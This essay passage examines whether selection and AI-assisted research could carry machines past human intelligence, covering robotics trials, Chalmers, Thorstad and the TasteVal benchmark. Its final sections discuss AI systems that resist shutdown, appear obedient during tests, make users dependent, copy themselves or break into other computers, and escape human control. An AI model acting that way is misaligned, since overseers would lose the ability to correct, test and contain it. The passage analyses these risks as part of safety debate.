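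| Robot that makes its own parts | It cannot replace worn parts and falls apart | Its own organisation |

By Jaeger's standard, only the robot that makes its own parts could have goals of its own. *A Matter of Time* (2026) similarly holds that an agent has to produce the structures through which it acts, and that persisting and using energy are not enough. But it adds that such self-production alone does not separate every organism from every possible machine.

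Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, accepts much of the same biology but concludes that machines could acquire the agency of living things if they sought their own energy, had bodies and reproduced. He thinks this could happen well before they were very intelligent, and points out that bacteria had agency long before any animal could think. If agency can exist with so little intelligence, a machine might also be very intelligent without having much agency.

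If an engineer designed one robot and selection happened to produce another with the same body and software, the two would behave the same way in every situation. The origin of their goals therefore could not make one more intelligent than the other. Animals do not choose their goals either, since they inherit hunger from their ancestors. The biological objection matters here only if there is something that a robot whose goals came from an engineer cannot do.

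Roli and colleagues suggest testing whether a machine can find a solution that nobody foresaw. Experimenters could disconnect the robot's charger and leave it in a building with a car battery, a solar panel and a stranger who might help. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test that researchers could adapt for this. Language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then faces ten new scenes.

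If robots improvised about as well as people in such a test, the biological objection's most important prediction would be wrong. If they failed, the cause could be a lack of goals of their own or poor training. Researchers could then give the robots more varied practice and see whether they still failed.

### What robots could do in 2026

The practical objection is usually called Moravec's paradox. Playing chess was easier to automate than walking through a cluttered room, although a small child can cross the room but can't play chess. Moravec's explanation was that evolution had been improving senses and movement for hundreds of millions of years, but abstract reasoning for very little time. This is a reason to expect capable robots later than capable software, but not to think them impossible. In 2023 Piekniewski said that robots were still very bad at physical tasks and that decades of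 growth in computing power had helped little.

Robots have improved a good deal since then. In December 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its model had solved a series of very difficult manipulation tasks after extra training. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a later model that recombines skills from different tasks. It used unfamiliar kitchen appliances and got a robot to fold laundry without any data of that robot doing so. The company calls these "the first signs of compositional generalization". The model can also operate an espresso machine, which is close to Piekniewski's coffee test, except that the test takes place in an unfamiliar house.

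The best evidence about how robots perform in unfamiliar houses comes from Figure, another robotics company. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure tested its humanoids in 30 homes that were new to them. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and they completed the whole task in 56 per cent of trials.

Other companies are also bringing humanoid robots into homes. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reports that 100 robots from GigaAI have entered household testing. In a model apartment, one served bread and reheated fried chicken in under eight minutes. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes a San Francisco company that offers cleaning by humanoids. These reports show that companies think the robots are ready to try, but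 they give less evidence than Figure's trials of how often the robots succeed.

Robots still need a lot of human help. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup* reports that in an early experiment, π0.7 succeeded with an air fryer only 5 per cent of the time. After researchers spent about half an hour improving their explanation of the task, the success rate rose to 95 per cent. The model evidently had most of the necessary skill, but it needed a person to explain the task better. Physical Intelligence also quotes a customer whose robots pack orders. The customer reports better success rates with each new model, but still employs a team that intervenes remotely.

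These results make the practical objection much weaker than it was in 2023. Robots can now do a range of household tasks in places they have not seen before, and they mainly lack reliability. The results weaken the biological objection less. An air fryer is new to the robot, but the people giving the instructions know what it is for, so using one is different from discovering that an engine block can open coconuts.

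They also give little support to the idea of evolving intelligent robots. Figure tested a version of its model trained without the company's data on human behaviour, and it succeeded in only 9 per cent of trials. Much of the robots' skill therefore comes from people, as it does for language models. A search that began with simple controllers would have no such data to learn from.

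## Would selection carry artificial systems past human ability?

The last premise of the evolutionary argument is that if artificial evolution produced a machine as capable as an average person, continued selection for ability would produce more capable ones. The main reason to expect this is that many limits on human intelligence come from biology. A brain has to run on the energy its owner can find, a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and much of what people learn is lost when they die.

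The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) describes other limits in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Microprocessors operate at least a million times as fast as neurons. If a machine could think that much faster than a person, it would have more than 11 days to consider each second of a conversation. People can't enlarge their skulls, but a program can run on more hardware. Raising and educating a new adult takes about 20 years, while each copy of a program has all the skills of the original from the start.

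Comparing the speeds of chips and neurons is misleading, because a brain uses billions of neurons at once, while a chip may need an enormous number of operations to produce a single word. Models in 2026 still take hours or days on long tasks. The ease of copying is a more reliable advantage. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), describes a Google DeepMind paper, *From AGI to ASI*, which considers a thousand copies of a human-level system. If the number grew tenfold every year, there would be 100 million after five years. Without any further selection, such a population might count as a superintelligence even if no copy were more intelligent than a person, though only for work that many copies can share.

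Artificial systems are free of biological limits, so they could become more intelligent than humans, but selection would still have to produce designs that use the extra capacity. For example, a computer can hold a program ten times as large as the one that reached human level, but the added parts help only if they do something useful.

### Chalmers's argument for going further

Chalmers divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. Machines first match human intelligence, then exceed that of the most intelligent human, and finally leave it far behind. His argument for the step from the first stage to the second runs roughly as follows:

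1. If people create human-level AI, they will do so by an extendible method, which means one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems.
2. If the method is extendible, people will soon be able to extend it.
3. Extending it will produce a machine more intelligent than any human.
4. Unless something such as a disaster or a ban prevents it, such a machine will therefore follow soon after human-level AI.

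By "soon" Chalmers means within decades. The second and third premises follow from the definition of an extendible method, so the argument depends on the first. He allows that the first human-level AI might come from a method that is not extendible, such as copying a brain, but copied brains running on fast hardware could help researchers find an extendible one. According to The New Atlantis, he said in a talk that simulated evolution was the most plausible way past human intelligence.

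It is less clear than he suggests that artificial evolution can be extended, since many of the experiments so far levelled off. Engineers would have to extend the world or the tests as well as the algorithm, and they might not learn how to do that from a method that produced human-level intelligence.

The final stage depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If each generation of machines designs a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent, the fiftieth successor is 117 times as intelligent as the first machine. But suppose the gains shrink by half each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on. The total gain then never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many generations follow. (The figures assume a scale on which "twice as intelligent" means something, and Chalmers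 accepts that the argument works on some scales and fails on others.)

### When good enough is enough

Natural selection favours intelligence only when it leads to more descendants, and often it does not. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) points out that horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000. Large brains can also help individuals while endangering their species. Klotz cites evidence that larger-brained birds have lower mortality rates, but that larger-brained mammals face a higher risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. Intelligence has also allowed humans to invent weapons that could wipe them out.

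This comparison is not a fair test of intelligence, because it sets a whole group of species, the horseshoe crabs, against a single species, *Homo sapiens*. Also, almost every lineage lacks general intelligence, so the longest-lived ones would probably lack it even if it were a great advantage. Klotz accepts that 300,000 years is too short to judge. The examples show that selection has no general tendency to increase intelligence, so an artificial world that rewarded only survival might fill up with long-lasting systems that lack general intelligence.

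An engineer can avoid that by rewarding ability directly, but selection may still stop raising ability once the best candidates get full marks. If they all answer 100 out of 100 questions correctly, their scores no longer show which is the most able, so someone has to keep writing harder tests.

Businesses may also prefer less able systems. Suppose a company earns 10 cents for each request that an AI system handles successfully. One system succeeds 90 per cent of the time and its computing costs 2 cents per request, so the average profit is 7 cents per request. A better system succeeds 98 per cent of the time but its computing costs 5 cents, so the average profit is only 4.8 cents. The company will run more copies of the worse system. For harder work, where a mistake can ruin a large project, the same calculation could favour the better one.

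### Can people select for more ability than they have?

Chalmers considers it unlikely that the limit on what people can create lies exactly at the human level. A limit there would be less of a coincidence if people had to judge the candidates. Hendrycks points out that people who try to reward a machine for being right reward it for saying what they think is right. Suppose a judge marks 100 answers and is mistaken about 20 of them. A candidate that gets every answer right scores 80, while one that makes all the judge's mistakes scores 100. Running selection for longer would then make the candidates agree more closely with the judge without making them more accurate.

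Contests between candidates avoid this problem. The rules of chess determine who wins, so nobody has to understand the moves. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player who is D points stronger than an opponent can expect an average score of

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A program that scores 64 per cent against its predecessor is 100 points stronger. After ten such steps it is 1,000 points stronger than the original, and would score 99.7 per cent against it. AlphaZero's games against itself worked in this way, although it learned by gradient descent instead of selection.

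A weakness of contests is that a candidate only has to beat its current opponents. If strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, selection can cycle among them without producing a better player. For a contest to matter outside the game, someone also has to write rules that reward the right skills.

Automatic checks are another solution, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Most people would need a while to find two numbers that multiply to 8,633, but they can check in a minute that 89 times 97 is correct. Likewise, independent checking programs accepted Alpöge and Claude's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day of its release in November 2026, far faster than anyone could have read it.

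Automatic checks work well in mathematics and much of programming. They are less useful in medicine or government, where results can take years to appear and have many causes. Selection could therefore take machines far past people in subjects with quick, reliable checks and leave them near the human level in others. It would produce a superintelligence only if the skills machines gained in subjects like mathematics carried over to subjects like medicine.

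### Would the improvements keep coming?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) is willing to assume that machines will approach human intelligence. He disputes the further claim that they will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even exponential growth can be slow. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years.

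Thorstad's strongest reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling, but research productivity fell by a factor of 18, so companies had to spend far more on research to keep pace. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

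Bottlenecks may also slow growth. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process by a factor of s, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1/(0.1 + 0.9/s)

If one part of a process takes 90% of the time, making that part 10 times as fast makes the whole process 5.3 times as fast, and making it 100 times as fast makes the whole process 9.2 times as fast. However fast that part becomes, the whole process can't become more than 10 times as fast, because the remaining part still takes as long as before. In AI research, this slow part might be building chip factories or waiting for experiments to finish.

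Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady gains in Elo points. This argument is weak because it depends on the scale used to measure ability. Each gain of 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in points is an exponential rise in the odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence.

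Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is also weak. He says that Alan Turing's ability differed relatively little from an average person's, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that one case from the early days of computing cannot show that such gains continue, and that Turing's talent for design may have been more than slightly above average.

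These objections count heavily against explosive growth but much less against machines that are moderately better than people. Thorstad himself says that diminishing returns may be no serious obstacle to research only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A search that slows down can still pass the human level if it does not slow too much first.

### AI systems that help to build AI

Machines may pass the human level without much selection if AI systems become good at AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of this ability by comparing how well models and 24 human experts chose experiments and drew conclusions from them on eight research tasks. Each model or expert described experiments to the same coding agent, which carried them out, so the results depended less on programming skill. Every attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip,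 and the best human attempt at each task was the standard for comparison.

The main measure compares how much computing a model and the expert need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing and the model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

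| Measure, for the leading models | Doubling time before December 2025 | Doubling time since |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency in reaching a given score | 14 months | 3 months |
| Final score, however much computing it took | 14.6 months | 14.6 months |

Models are therefore becoming more efficient at an accelerating rate, while the quality of their final results improves at the same pace as before. The confidence interval for the doubling time of efficiency runs from 1.7 to 5 months, so a year of growth could improve efficiency anywhere from 5-fold to 133-fold.

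Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to give quick feedback and easily checked results, which probably favours the models. The problems were also set in advance, so the test does not show whether models can decide which problems are worth solving. Cheating does not seem to explain the results. An automatic auditor looked for it, the researchers confirmed each suspected case by hand, and no final submission from the strongest models failed the check.

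The evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. The company reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate.

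The following month Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, explains that these systems help design models, adjust settings, generate training data and find errors. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks, but that is weak evidence of faster progress, since a company can quickly release several versions of similar quality.

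Both statements could be true. If good ideas are becoming harder to find, AI may be doing a growing share of the work just to keep progress at its old rate, so a company could depend heavily on AI without speeding up. The effect may also have grown between the two statements, but a month is too short to tell.

None of this yet runs by itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that when AI systems improve themselves in a loop without human help, the gains usually level off quickly. People doing AI-assisted research can get past a plateau by changing the goal, the data or the design. Such research is therefore more likely than selection alone to carry machines past human ability, though researchers may use selection too.

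### What selection would do to goals

A machine that passed human ability through selection might not pursue the goals its designers intended. Selection favours whatever drives helped earlier generations to leave copies, and those drives can have bad effects when conditions change. Hendrycks gives the example of the human appetite for sugar and fat, which contributes to obesity where food is plentiful.

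In software, the gap between what people want and what selection rewards could be harder to see. Suppose a company copies its AI assistants in proportion to how many customers keep using them. Each month, ordinary assistants keep 90 per cent of their customers. A variant that makes people dependent on it keeps 94.5 per cent, which is 1.05 times as many. If the variant begins as 1 per cent of the assistants, it makes up 57 per cent after 100 months, even if nobody at the company wants dependent customers and no assistant intends to create them.

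Hendrycks argues that this will happen widely because AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection: they vary, new versions resemble old ones, and some versions spread more than others. He also argues that competition will favour selfish systems, meaning those whose behaviour spreads their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they have any selfish intention. For example, a system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. Systems that are harder to switch off are likely to last longer, and companies that insist on safer systems may lose to those that do not.

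The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, agree that AI systems meet the three conditions but deny that this makes them selfish. Dogs meet the conditions too, and people have bred many of them to be gentle and obedient. They think the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Developers now decide which AI systems to copy and have reasons to reject systems that deceive or disobey them, so AI systems are more like domesticated animals than wild ones.

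Domesticated AI systems could still be unsafe. Boudry and Friederich note that people have also bred aggressive dogs, and that an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human control, selection would favour whatever helped them spread and avoid removal, which could be very dangerous.

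The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are more worried that this could happen soon. In a 2026 paper summarised in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where nobody does. Many real cases may fall in between.

| Who decides what to copy | Example | What selection favours |
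|---|---|---|
| One developer | A company tests new versions before release | Whatever the tests reward, including the appearance of obedience |
| Many separate users | People modify and share a model that anyone can download | Whatever each user wants, from helpfulness to skill at hacking |
| Nobody | Programs spread between computers by themselves | Copying quickly and avoiding removal |

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies to Müller and colleagues, who consider a population with many separate selectors to be closer to an ecosystem than to breeding. He answers that farmers all over the world domesticated crops and animals without a central plan. He also notes that people still set the tests in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite themselves. That is true of the machine as Zhang, Hu and colleagues built it, but it shows only that this system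 is still under control.

Their disagreement about intelligence matters more. Müller and colleagues argue that breeding AI for cognitive ability differs from breeding cows for milk, because human control depends on people being more intelligent than what they breed. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed people without becoming any harder to control. This comparison gives little reassurance, because a chess program deals only with positions on a board, while a system that can write software and understand its operators' instructions could interfere with their control.

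In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that breeders can test only how a system behaves, and so may miss rare failures. Suppose a system does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. If its developers run 1,000 tests, they have a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If they then release it, they can expect about 100 dangerous incidents in a million tasks. Selection can make this worse, because it favours systems whose faults rarely show up in tests.

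They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so, but accept that these abilities did not come from evolution. Self-copying would begin an evolutionary process only if the copies varied, passed on their differences and kept spreading. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want people to keep complete, central control over the reproduction of AI systems. Boudry also supports measures against self-copying AI, though he thinks defenders could contain it as they do computer viruses.

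Even if humans controlled the copying of AI systems, a system with no history of selection for survival might resist being switched off simply because that would stop it from finishing its task. Boudry considers this argument weak and speculative, but it does not depend on whether AI systems are domesticated or feral.

If AI systems escaped human control, selection would not necessarily make them more intelligent. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without becoming more intelligent, and computer viruses spread with very little code. A smaller program can copy itself faster and run on more machines, so the most widespread descendants of programs with human-level ability might be less intelligent than their ancestors.
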